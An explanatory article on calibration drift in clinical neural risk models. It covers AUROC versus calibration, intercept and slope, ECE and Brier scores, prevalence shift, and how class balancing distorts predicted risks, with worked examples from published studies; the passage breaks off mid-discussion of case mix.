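# Calibration drift in neural risk models and recalibration with isotonic regression

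## Ranking patients and estimating their risk

A clinical risk model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition or will have some event, such as death in hospital. Many are short formulas that use about a dozen measurements. A neural risk model instead uses a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of weights fitted to the records of past patients. A good model ranks patients who will have the event above those who will not, which is called discrimination. Its probabilities should also match the outcomes, which is called calibration. Among patients given a 10% risk, for example, about 10 in 100 should have the event.

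Neural risk models often lose calibration but keep most of their discrimination when they are used at another hospital or after a few years. This loss is called calibration drift. Recalibration corrects the predicted probabilities with a separate function and leaves the network unchanged. Isotonic regression does this with a step function that never decreases, fitted to patients with known outcomes.

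### A model of death in hospital

Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, built a neural risk model for patients who are still in intensive care 48 hours after arriving there. The model uses the patient's age, sex, and readings of 15 vital signs and 27 laboratory tests from those 48 hours to estimate the probability that the patient will die before leaving hospital. The training patients all came from one hospital in Boston, where about 13% of them died.

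A risk estimate matters once somebody acts on it, usually by applying a threshold. Patients above the threshold get a treatment, a referral or a visit, while care for the rest doesn't change. In *Improving palliative care with deep learning*, Avati, Jung and colleagues (2018) ran a network every night on the records of all inpatients at Stanford. It estimated each patient's chance of dying 3 to 12 months later, and the palliative care team received a list of the patients above the threshold.

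Alerts work in the same way, though the score behind them need not be a probability. At Inha University Hospital in South Korea, a deep-learning program called DeepCARS turns four routine vital signs into a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff at 95. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, followed a year of ward admissions there. The alert fired in 2,906 of 35,627 admissions, and 1.58% of those patients had a cardiac arrest on the ward, against 0.07% of the rest, so the score separates patients very well. But a score of 95 corresponds to far less than a 95% chance of cardiac arrest. Prompt treatment after the alert may have prevented some arrests, yet even among patients for whom staff took no action within 24 hours, the rate was only 2.07%, less than a fortieth of what the score would imply if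 read as a percentage.

### Ranking, and what it leaves out

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Here are the predicted risks of death for eight invented patients, along with the same risks halved.

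| Patient | Predicted risk | Halved risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | died |
| B | 70% | 35% | died |
| C | 60% | 30% | survived |
| D | 40% | 20% | died |
| E | 20% | 10% | survived |
| F | 15% | 7.5% | survived |
| G | 10% | 5% | survived |
| H | 5% | 2.5% | survived |

Three patients died and five survived, so there are 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. In 14 of these pairs, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk. The exception is the pair of D, who died, and C, who survived. The AUROC is therefore 14/15, or 0.93.

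The original risks add up to 3.0 expected deaths, and three patients died. The halved risks add up to 1.5, half the number of deaths that occurred, but the AUROC is still 14/15 because halving keeps the patients in the same order. Suppose a senior doctor reviews every patient with a predicted risk of 50% or above. With the original risks, the doctor would review A, B and C, two of whom died, but with the halved risks the doctor would review nobody.

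Any change that keeps the order of patients' predicted risks leaves the AUROC unchanged. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would put a woman who almost certainly has cancer below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery, but the AUROC would stay the same. For the same reason, a correction that strictly preserves order cannot improve the ranking.

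A model can also be calibrated without discriminating between patients. If it assigns all eight patients a risk of 37.5%, the expected number of deaths is again exactly three, but the AUROC is 0.5 and the model is no help in choosing whom to see first.

In the same 2024 paper, Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUROC against researchers who call it misleading when the outcome is rare. Their defence seems right, because the AUROC measures how well a model separates two groups of patients, and problems arise when readers take it to measure more than that.

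### Measuring calibration

Eight patients are too few for anything beyond comparing totals, so this example uses 1,000 invented patients. The model gives 800 of them a risk of 5%, and 40 die. It gives the other 200 a risk of 40%, and 80 die, so the model is perfectly calibrated. A second version of the model halves every risk, to 2.5% and 20%, while the number of deaths stays at 120.

A calibration curve plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of the outcome on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. The halved model has one point at 2.5% predicted and 5% observed and another at 20% predicted and 40% observed, both above the diagonal because it underestimates risk. Real predictions take many values, so analysts either sort patients into groups, often ten of equal size, or draw a smooth curve. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) favour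 the smooth curve in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, the reporting guideline for prediction models in medicine.

The calibration intercept reduces the overall error in level to one number. It works on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a risk of 20% has odds of 1 to 4, and the natural logarithm of those odds is −1.39. The intercept is the value a in

log-odds of the observed outcome = a + log-odds of the predicted risk,

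that is, the amount one must add to every patient's log-odds to bring the expected number of deaths into line with the actual number. For the halved model a is 0.86. Adding it turns 2.5% into 5.7% and 20% into 37%, and 800 × 0.057 + 200 × 0.371 comes to 120 deaths. A positive intercept means that the model underestimates risk, and a negative one that it overestimates. When Van Calster and colleagues checked ADNEX on 894 women, the AUROC was 0.91 and the intercept was 0.81. The predicted risks added up to about 353 malignant tumours, and 434 women had one.

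In the halved example, the single shift corrects the total but leaves both groups slightly wrong, at 5.7% where 5% died and 37% where 40% died. The calibration slope measures whether the predictions are spread correctly. It is a multiplier, b, added in front of the predicted log-odds in the same equation. For the halved model, the two groups' observed log-odds are 2.54 apart and their predicted log-odds are 2.28 apart, so the slope is 2.54/2.28, or 1.11, and the predictions are a little too close together.

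In a flexible model, the main concern is a calibration slope below 1, which means that predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. When Uddin and colleagues applied their recalibrated model to 205 other American hospitals, the intercept was −0.08 and the slope was 0.72. With that slope and no further shift, a predicted 90% corresponds to a true 83%, and a predicted 1% to 3.5%. A reader who checked only the intercept would have missed the problem. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Calibration* that even a good intercept and a good slope together do not guarantee a good curve, because a curve can bend away from the diagonal and back again.

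The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of patients, weighted by group size. In the halved example, the gap is 2.5 percentage points for 80% of patients and 20 points for the other 20%, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.06. The result depends on how the analyst groups patients, because overestimates and underestimates of risk cancel when they fall in the same group.

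The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with death as 1 and survival as 0. Lower is better. Patient A, who died with a predicted risk of 80%, contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Halving the predicted risk to 40% raises this contribution to 0.36. Over all eight patients, the score is 0.116 for the original risks and 0.191 for the halved ones. Ranking and calibration both affect the score, so a poor score alone does not show which is at fault.

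A Brier score also means little without a baseline, since it depends on how common the outcome is. The natural baseline is a model that gives every patient the overall death rate q, which scores q(1 − q). That is 0.25 when half the patients die and 0.0099 when 1% do. In the outside hospitals of Uddin and colleagues, 11.9% of patients died, so the baseline is 0.119 × 0.881 = 0.105. Their neural model had a good AUROC there, 0.81, but its raw Brier score was 0.174, which is worse than the baseline.

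The network overestimated risk everywhere because the researchers had trained it on roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors to help it learn from a rare outcome. They then corrected its predictions with Platt scaling, which uses a logistic curve with an intercept and a slope, fitted on Boston patients held out of training. The Brier score in the outside hospitals fell to 0.088. At the Boston hospital, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from between 0.17 and 0.19 to between 0.010 and 0.015.

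Some neural models start out better calibrated. The Stanford network had an AUROC of 0.93 and a Brier score of 0.042. About 7% of the patients in its population died, so predicting a 7% risk for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.065. Avati and colleagues found the network reasonably calibrated, though its estimates were slightly too low for the patients at highest risk.

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of the 2024 paper on performance measures, recommends that any study report the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of whether decisions improve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. The list does not include the ECE or the Brier score, which are useful for comparing versions of a model on the same patients but are poor substitutes for looking at the calibration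 plot.

### What a wrong risk costs

Choosing a probability threshold means judging how much harm is acceptable. Doctors often use 10% for ADNEX. If the model is well calibrated, one in ten women at that threshold has a malignant tumour, so doctors accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. If the model overestimates risk, and women with a predicted 10% have a true risk of 5%, surgeons perform 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one among women at the threshold. Nobody decided that this higher ratio was acceptable, but it arises because the protocol still uses 10%.

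Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a comparison of QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, two models that predict ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. Their AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham selects 206. Choosing by AUROC alone would therefore favor the model that selects almost twice as many men for treatment. Neither model is a neural network, but miscalibration affects decisions at a threshold in the same way for both kinds of model.

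Harm from underestimated risk is harder to notice, because the patients it affects are never flagged. In the halved example, a ward that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 30% would treat none of the 200 high-risk patients, 80 of whom die.

Sometimes patients are told the predicted probability itself, with no threshold applied. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of couples who ask how likely fertility treatment is to end in a birth. An overestimate gives them false hope, whatever the model's AUROC.

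If a team always reviews the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, only the ranking matters, and errors that preserve it do not affect who is selected. Uddin and colleagues calculated that flagging the 10% of patients at highest risk in the outside hospitals would catch 40% of the deaths. Halving every predicted risk would not change that figure. But such errors can change who is flagged when a hospital uses a fixed risk cut-off, as most alert systems do.

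### Which patients are which

Most recalibration work depends on keeping groups of patients separate, but the terms for these groups can be confusing. Collins and colleagues point out that "validation data" can mean either the patients used to tune a model or those used to evaluate it. The scoping review *Guidelines and quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models in healthcare* stresses strict separation of training, tuning and test sets, since any overlap makes a model look better than it is.

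The network learns its weights from the training data, which in the Boston study were 14,172 intensive care stays. The validation split is a separate group from the same development data, held out of training. Uddin and colleagues used its 3,037 stays to decide when to stop training, choose between models and fit the Platt scaling. A test set is used only to evaluate the finished model. The study had several: 3,038 stays from the same years as the training data, two later groups of 6,142 and 4,753 from the same hospital, and 54,696 stays from outside hospitals.

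Local data are patients with known outcomes from the hospital that will use the model. Even a carefully held-out validation split cannot replace them, because its patients come from the place and years in which the model was built. The Boston correction brought the calibration slope to between 0.90 and 0.98 on the Boston test sets but left it at 0.72 elsewhere. Uddin and colleagues concluded that any new hospital would have to recalibrate the model on its own patients before using it.

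## Checking a model's calibration at a new hospital

Before correcting a model's predicted risks, a hospital needs to know how far off they are and in which direction. To find out, an analyst runs the model on local patients with known outcomes, checks whether the AUROC has held, compares the average predicted risk with the observed event rate, draws a calibration curve, and estimates the calibration intercept and slope.

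### Running the model unchanged

The new hospital keeps the network's weights and prepares the data as the developers did. The preparation is easy to get wrong. *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes PRIME-MoE, a network that estimates, at the end of an operation, the probability that the patient will die before leaving hospital. When a patient has no reading at all for a measurement, the program fills the gap with the training patients' median. A new hospital that used its own median would be testing a slightly different model.

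Data from a new site may lack one of a model's inputs. Carroll, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models*, tested three models that predict whether a child will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. One input is whether the child was a surgical or medical patient, which the billing database did not record. The researchers therefore counted a child as surgical if the bill showed an operating-room charge or procedure. To check whether the billing data made the models perform worse, they first fitted the same models to billing records from the hospital where the models were developed. The AUROCs were 0.76, 0.84 and 0.79, against 0.76, 0.83 and 0.80 in the original medical records. They then tested the models at the other 47 hospitals in the database. Without the first check, they could not have known whether poor results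 at those hospitals came from the data or the models.

For checking calibration, the number of outcomes matters more than the number of patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. A rare outcome therefore requires a very large sample. One of the test sets for PRIME-MoE contained 14,749 operations but only 53 deaths, and at that rate a hospital would need about 28,000 operations to see 100 deaths.

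A correction fitted to the same patients used to check a model would hide how the original model performed. For this reason, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay*, did not correct their model's risks at a second hospital, even though the risks were far too low.

### Checking the ranking first

A model's AUROC is often somewhat lower at a new hospital, and part of the fall may occur because the patients there are more alike. Similar patients have similar predicted risks, which makes them harder to tell apart. Van Calster and colleagues cite an external test of 104 cardiovascular disease models, in which the median AUROC was 0.76 on the development data and 0.64 on new data from clinical trials. Trials often enrol a narrower range of people than ordinary practice does. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the median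 to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the patients being more alike.

If the AUROC falls much further, there is little point in recalibrating. Sybil, a deep network, estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single CT scan. It was trained on screening scans of heavy smokers, and its AUROC in that setting reached 0.96. Li, Salehjahromi and colleagues (2025), in *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*, ran the published network without retraining on 301 patients at a cancer hospital in Texas. All had lung nodules that had not shrunk for at least three months, and 62 were later diagnosed with lung cancer. The AUROC for one-year risk was 0.666 (95% interval 0.597 to 0.740).

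Many of these patients had received a contrast agent for their scans, while Sybil was trained on scans without it. This difference explained very little of the low AUROC, which was still only 0.678 among the 121 patients scanned without contrast.

Sybil's calibration was wrong too. Its low risks were too low and its high risks too high. Recalibration could repair that, but Sybil also ranked many patients in the wrong order. Pairing each of the 62 patients who had cancer with each of the 239 who did not gives 14,818 pairs, and in about 4,900 of them Sybil gave the higher risk to the patient without cancer. A correction that never decreases as the score rises can at best give both patients in such a pair the same risk.

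Suppose the log-odds scores of patients with and without cancer follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.666 and cancer in 21% of patients, perfect recalibration would then give only about 12% of patients a risk below 10%, the line Li and colleagues draw between low-risk and high-risk nodules. The risks would be well calibrated, but about 88% of patients would still count as high-risk.

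The Brock model, a formula that uses a nodule's size and appearance along with facts about the patient, also ranked these patients poorly, with an AUROC of 0.679. The researchers had excluded nodules that looked plainly benign, as well as large or fast-growing ones that strongly suggested cancer, which removed the easy cases. They also fitted new models to these patients. The best reached 0.729, but its interval was wide, from 0.597 to 0.861. Ranking these patients better probably requires information beyond the scan and the Brock variables.

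### Average risk and the calibration curve

After confirming that the model still ranks patients well by risk, the analyst averages the predicted risks and compares this average with the share of patients who had the outcome. Researchers often report the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, which is below 1 when the model overestimates risk.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, covering 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. EuroSCORE is not a neural network, but average predicted risk can be compared with the observed death rate in the same way for any model. At the start of the period, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, so the ratio of observed to expected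 deaths fell from 0.73 to 0.37. The AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

A model's calibration at one hospital is a poor guide to its calibration at another. In the same article, Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts in-hospital death from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.65, and the 95% prediction interval for a new group of patients was 0.23 to 1.89. At a new hospital, the model could therefore predict more than four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

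Errors in different patients can cancel out and make the averages agree, so the analyst also draws a calibration curve. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, a study of how models at several hospitals changed over the years, sorts patients into groups of equal size because this makes the curve less noisy.

Each point on the calibration curve needs a confidence interval. If 10 of the 200 patients in a group die, the observed risk is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2.7% to 9%, so an average predicted risk of 8% would not be clear evidence of an error. The curve is often least certain at high predicted risks. In *Development and validation of an early warning model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, for example, the vast majority of predictions were below 20%, and there were too few above 20% to judge calibration in that range.

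Four patterns account for most of what analysts see.

| Error | Calibration curve | Intercept, with slope held at 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks too high for everyone | Below the diagonal | Negative | Near 1 |
| Risks too low for everyone | Above the diagonal | Positive | Near 1 |
| Risks too extreme | Above the diagonal at low risks, below it at high risks | May be near 0 | Below 1 |
| Risks too modest | Below the diagonal at low risks, above it at high risks | May be near 0 | Above 1 |

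The review *Perioperative risk scores* gives an example of a model whose predictions are too extreme. Of the patients it assigns a risk near 100%, 75% have the outcome, and of those it assigns a risk near 0%, 25% do. Its predictions for patients in the middle may still be well calibrated.

A model can be miscalibrated in more than one way at once. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on thyroid cancer patients at a new centre. The AUROC was close to 0.90, but the calibration slope was 0.304, so the predicted risks were much too extreme. The ratio of observed to expected outcomes was 0.613, so the risks were also too high on average.

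The same model can have different faults at different hospitals. The readmission models that Carroll and colleagues tested are logistic regressions with four to seven predictors, much simpler than a neural network. One covers children with no hospital stay in the past six months, one covers children with such a stay, and one covers infants under six months old. Their median AUROCs across the other 47 hospitals were 0.64, 0.73 and 0.65. These values are modest but almost the same as in 2019 at the hospital where the models originated, so moving to other hospitals had little effect on how well the models ranked patients by risk.

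Of the 47 hospitals, the model for children without a recent stay was adequately calibrated at only 9, the model for children with a recent stay at 3, and the infant model at 9. Carroll and colleagues show the recent-stay model's calibration curves at four hospitals, and no single correction could suit all four. One hospital's curve lies on the diagonal. At another, the model underestimates risk throughout. At the remaining two, the error grows towards the high-risk end, but the model underestimates risk at one and overestimates it at the other.

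The model for children with a recent stay ranks patients best but has adequate calibration at the fewest hospitals, and sample size may be part of the reason. Carroll and colleagues tested whether each hospital's calibration slope differed significantly from 1 and its intercept from 0. Such tests detect smaller errors when there are more events, and this model had an average of about 1,090 readmissions per hospital, compared with about 590 and 320 for the other two. A significance test does not measure the size of an error, so the calibration curve and the intervals are a better basis for judging whether the error matters.

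### Intercept and slope

The calibration intercept and slope summarize the curve in two numbers. Some researchers estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, while others estimate both together, and the two methods can give very different intercepts for the same patients.

Take 1,000 invented patients at a new hospital.

| Patients | Predicted risk | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Observed risk |
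|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5% | 40 | 64 | 8% |
| 200 | 40% | 80 | 56 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 12% on average | 120 | 120 | 12% on average |

The predicted and observed numbers of deaths are equal, so the intercept is exactly 0 when the slope is held at 1. When the analyst estimates both together, the slope is 0.59 and the intercept is −0.71. Reading −0.71 as the overall error would wrongly suggest that the model predicts far too many deaths.

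The joint intercept describes calibration only at a predicted risk of 50%. The log-odds there are 0, so the slope term disappears and the intercept alone gives the corrected log-odds. Here the intercept is −0.71, which means that a predicted 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 33%. In a hospital where hardly any patient has a predicted risk near 50%, the joint intercept describes an almost empty part of the scale.

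Published papers report both kinds of calibration intercept, often under the same name. *Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms*, a comparison of models that tell type 1 from type 2 diabetes in young adults, gives the intercept with the slope held at 1 and labels it as such. Its neural network had a slope of 0.995 on outside patients, so not every network exaggerates risks. Huang and colleagues estimated the intercept and slope together. They trained one version of PRIME-MoE on patients from a hospital in Seoul and another on patients from a hospital in Chengdu, then tested each in both places.

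| Trained in | Tested in | AUROC | Slope | Joint intercept | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Seoul | 0.937 | 0.35 | −4.06 | 0.054 |
| Seoul | Chengdu | 0.878 | 0.28 | −4.63 | 0.063 |
| Chengdu | Chengdu | 0.907 | 0.40 | −4.11 | 0.048 |
| Chengdu | Seoul | 0.908 | 0.49 | −3.85 | 0.067 |

For the Seoul version on the Seoul test set, an intercept of −4.06 and a slope of 0.35 mean that a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a real risk of 1.7%, and a predicted 90% to 3.6%. In that test set, 0.65% of patients died. If the predictions were too high in every group of patients, as these figures suggest, an ECE of 0.054 puts the average predicted risk at about 6%, or about nine times the real rate. The Brier score is also poor, at 0.045 against 0.006 for a model that gives every patient the average risk.

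Calibration results from a new hospital need to be compared with those from the original hospital, because poor calibration may predate the move. The Seoul version had a calibration slope of 0.28 in Chengdu, but its slope was already 0.35 in Seoul. The Chengdu version even had a better slope in Seoul than in Chengdu. Huang and colleagues had trained the network to give extra weight to the rare deaths, which would help to explain why its risks are too high overall, as the Boston model's were, but not why they are so extreme. A slope as low as 0.35 usually points to overfitting, in which a model picks up chance patterns in its training patients.

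Those original results have to come from patients whom the developers did not use to fit the model. Hu and colleagues built a model that predicts a stay of more than 12 days after aortic aneurysm repair, and they report an intercept of 0.005 and a slope of 1.007 at the first hospital. The model is a logistic regression that combines five clinical facts with two features that a deep network extracts from a CT scan. The standard way of fitting a logistic regression gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on the training patients, whether or not the model works for anyone else. Hu and colleagues calculated their figures on the patients they used for fitting, so near-perfect results were almost automatic.

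At the second hospital, on 232 patients, the AUROC was 0.958, slightly below the 0.971 at the first. The calibration intercept was 1.633 (95% interval 0.905 to 2.361) and the slope was 0.859, so the model badly underestimated risk. A predicted 10% corresponds to a real risk of about 36% if the intercept was estimated with the slope fixed at 1, or about 44% if the two were estimated together. Long stays were more common at the second hospital, at 35% of patients against 21%.

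The calibration error changes which patients a fixed threshold flags. Hu and colleagues chose a cut-off of 30% at the first hospital, where it caught 104 of 114 long stays. At the second hospital, the same cut-off caught 60 of 82. Of the 64 patients it flagged there, 60 did stay long, so the cut-off was in effect much stricter, and it missed 22 patients whom a hospital might have planned for.

Hu and colleagues take the slope, which does not differ significantly from 1, as a sign that the model kept the relative order of patients' risks. But the AUROC measures that order, and the slope can be far from 1 even when the order is perfect. The slope's interval also runs from 0.634 to 1.085, so with only 82 long stays, the data fit both a model whose risks are spread correctly and one whose risks are clearly too extreme.

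Calibration intercepts and slopes can vary widely between hospitals in a single study. In the COVID-19 early warning study, the random forest's intercept ranged from −0.37 to 0.49 across hospitals, and its slope from 0.55 to 1.11. Logistic regression models in the same study had slopes from 0.69 to 1.42, so their predicted risks were too extreme at some hospitals and too modest at others.

### Repeating the check in later years

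The same check works for a later year at the hospitals that supplied the training data. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used 2003 admissions to American Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models of kidney injury that begins in hospital, including regressions, a random forest and a neural network. They then tested every model on each of the next nine years.

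The AUROCs stayed at roughly 0.75, but all the models came to overestimate risk. The share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model whose average prediction stayed at 7.7% would have overestimated the average risk by about a quarter by the end. The overestimate grew over the years for the regressions but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network. These two models also remained accurate over probability ranges that included more of the patients.

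*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* uses a simulation to isolate the effect of a rising or falling event rate. The intercept of a model that was never updated moved further from zero at every check, while its slope stayed within 0.02 of 1. Its C-index, a version of the AUROC for the time until an event, was the same as for models that were kept updated, so monitoring only the ranking would have missed the problem.

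Davis's kidney results might have been peculiar to that outcome, so a companion study followed the same seven methods on deaths within 30 days of admission. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that covers both studies, reports that the models again kept their ability to rank patients by risk. Calibration worsened for every method, though less for the random forest and the neural network than for most of the regressions. One regression did about as well as the random forest. It used an L2 penalty, which shrinks a model's coefficients towards zero to limit overfitting. Some of the networks' advantage may therefore come from stronger limits on overfitting, which a simpler model can also have.

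Both studies used one health system, and results from elsewhere are mixed. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmission in which logistic regression kept calibration slopes of about 1 in later periods, while deep neural networks underestimated risk in the highest-risk groups. The thesis recommends checking regressions more often than networks. This fits the Veterans Affairs data, but the readmission study does not support checking networks less often.

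## Finding out why the risk estimates are wrong

Several causes can produce the same calibration error. If a model's predicted risks are too high for everyone, the disease may be rarer at the new hospital, treatment may have improved, or the developers may have trained the network on an artificial mix of patients. The right response depends on the cause. A training error affects every hospital that uses the model, but if the error comes from one laboratory recording a test in an unusual way, that laboratory can change its records.

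### When the outcome becomes rarer or more common

The simplest cause is a prevalence shift, in which the outcome becomes more or less common but patients with it, and patients without it, look the same as before. Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the resulting error. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds of disease, given the patient's data = odds of disease in the whole population × likelihood ratio.

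The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such data occur in patients with the disease than in patients without it. Both groups look the same at the two hospitals, so this ratio doesn't change. Only the population odds differ, which gives

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds).

Suppose 20% of patients have the disease at the old hospital and 5% at the new one. The prevalence odds fall from 0.25 to 0.053, so every patient's odds are multiplied by 0.21. A stated risk of 40% has odds of 0.667, which become 0.140, a risk of 12.3%.

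Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose that at both hospitals, the model assigns a 40% risk to 24% of patients with the disease and to 9% of patients without it.

| | Old hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 400 | 100 |
| Those given a risk of 40% | 96 | 24 |
| Patients without the disease | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| Those given a risk of 40% | 144 | 171 |
| Share with the disease among all given 40% | 96 of 240, or 40% | 24 of 195, or 12.3% |

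The multiplier is the same for everyone, so the patients stay in the same order and the AUROC does not change. On the log-odds scale, the calibration slope stays at 1 and the intercept is the logarithm of the multiplier, here −1.56. The error in percentage points depends on the stated risk. A stated 10% should be 2.3%, 80% should be 46%, and 99.5% should be 97.7%. This is why *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that the correction may matter little for a model that separates the two groups very well.

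The formula is correct only if the model was calibrated before the move and nothing except prevalence has changed. An analyst can test the second condition by checking whether any given cut-off identifies the same share of patients with the outcome at both hospitals, as it would if only prevalence had changed.

The aneurysm-repair model from the previous section fails this test. Its 30% cut-off caught 91% of long stays at the first hospital and only 73% at the second, though the 91% comes from the patients used to fit the model. The rise in long stays by itself would roughly double the odds and turn a predicted 10% into about 19%, but the observed rate was at least 36%. The rise therefore explains less than half of the error on the log-odds scale.

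### Errors that come from training

Developers often balance their training data, as those of the Boston intensive care model did. Three methods are common. Undersampling discards patients without the outcome until the two groups are equal in size, and oversampling duplicates patients with the outcome. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial patients whose measurements lie between those of similar real patients with the outcome.

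When a model is fitted to balanced data, half the patients in that data have the outcome. The formula then applies with 50% as the old prevalence, even if the model is used only in its original hospital. The log-odds at 50% are 0, so the calibration intercept should equal the log-odds of the true event rate.

Two studies let us check this prediction. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained clinical models on ten datasets and changed only the balance of the training data. One model was a neural network, built on a survey of 253,680 Americans, that predicts whether an adult reports having diabetes. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, fitted logistic regressions to data on ovarian tumours.

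| Model | Event rate | Intercept from the formula | Intercept without balancing | Intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, diabetes (Andersen and colleagues) | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 undersampled, −1.71 oversampled, −1.47 SMOTE |
| Logistic regression, ovarian cancer (van den Goorbergh and colleagues) | 19.2% | −1.44 | 0.06 | −1.50 undersampled, −1.32 SMOTE |
| Gradient boosting, survival of sepsis (Andersen and colleagues) | 92.6% | 2.53 | −0.46 | 2.53 to 2.54 for all three methods |

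The sepsis model predicts survival, the more common outcome, so balancing made its probabilities too low instead of too high.

Balancing the classes had no compensating benefit. The AUROC of the diabetes network fell from 0.83 to 0.82 with undersampling or oversampling and to 0.80 with SMOTE. Its Brier score rose from 0.098 to between 0.160 and 0.183, worse than the 0.120 from giving everyone the average risk. Balanced models find more of the patients with the outcome at a cut-off of 50%, but van den Goorbergh and colleagues got similar results from the model trained without balancing by lowering the cut-off to 19.2%.

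Class weighting keeps the same training patients but makes errors on the rare group count for more. In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) worked out that if a network minimises its weighted errors, its predicted odds are the true odds multiplied by β/(1 − β), where β is the weight on patients with the disease and 1 − β is the weight on the others. A weight of 0.99 multiplies the odds by 99, so a patient with a true risk of 1% receives a prediction of 50%.

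They tested this on a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, trained on 112,120 images with weights β of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. With equal weights (β = 0.5), the calibration curve lay on the diagonal. With the heavier weights, it moved off the diagonal by nearly the amount the formula gives, and dividing the predicted odds by β/(1 − β) returned it to the diagonal.

These formulas do not apply to every model or balancing method. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found that class weights barely changed the calibration of random forests and boosted trees, whose average ECE was 0.058 with weights and 0.052 without. The prevalence formula corrected the risk estimates after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial patients differ from real patients with the outcome. In the diabetes network, SMOTE also lowered the calibration slope from 0.91 to 0.62, which no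 change in prevalence can do.

Undersampling worsened calibration the most in Liu's tests. On a dataset with 34 events among 2,417 records, it raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of this increase to the small training set, about 50 records, because a balanced random sample of that size gave almost the same error. But both samples were balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having few records from that of an artificial prevalence. A model with weak predictors, trained on equal numbers of events and non-events, predicts an average risk near 50%. When the true rate is 1.4%, that alone could produce an error of this size.

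Errors from training are easy to miss because researchers who balance their data seldom check for them. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the SMOTE balancing method, found that none of 71 empirical studies reported any measure of calibration. It also cites simulations in which recalibration could not always correct these errors.

This error already appears on the developers' own test patients, which helps a hospital identify it. At the Boston death rate of about 13%, balanced training multiplies the odds by almost 7, so a true risk of 10% comes out at about 43%. If the developers balanced the data and never corrected the result, the old prevalence in the formula is that of the balanced training set, usually 50%, whatever the rate at their hospital.

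### Causes, effects and case mix

Prevalence is one part of case mix, the makeup of the patient population. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2025) argues that how a change in case mix affects a model depends on whether the model's inputs are causes or effects of the outcome it predicts.

Van Amsterdam distinguishes discrimination, which depends on the features of patients with and without the outcome, from calibration, which depends on how often the outcome occurs among patients with the same features. Van Amsterdam then defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, with no change in how they lead to their effects.

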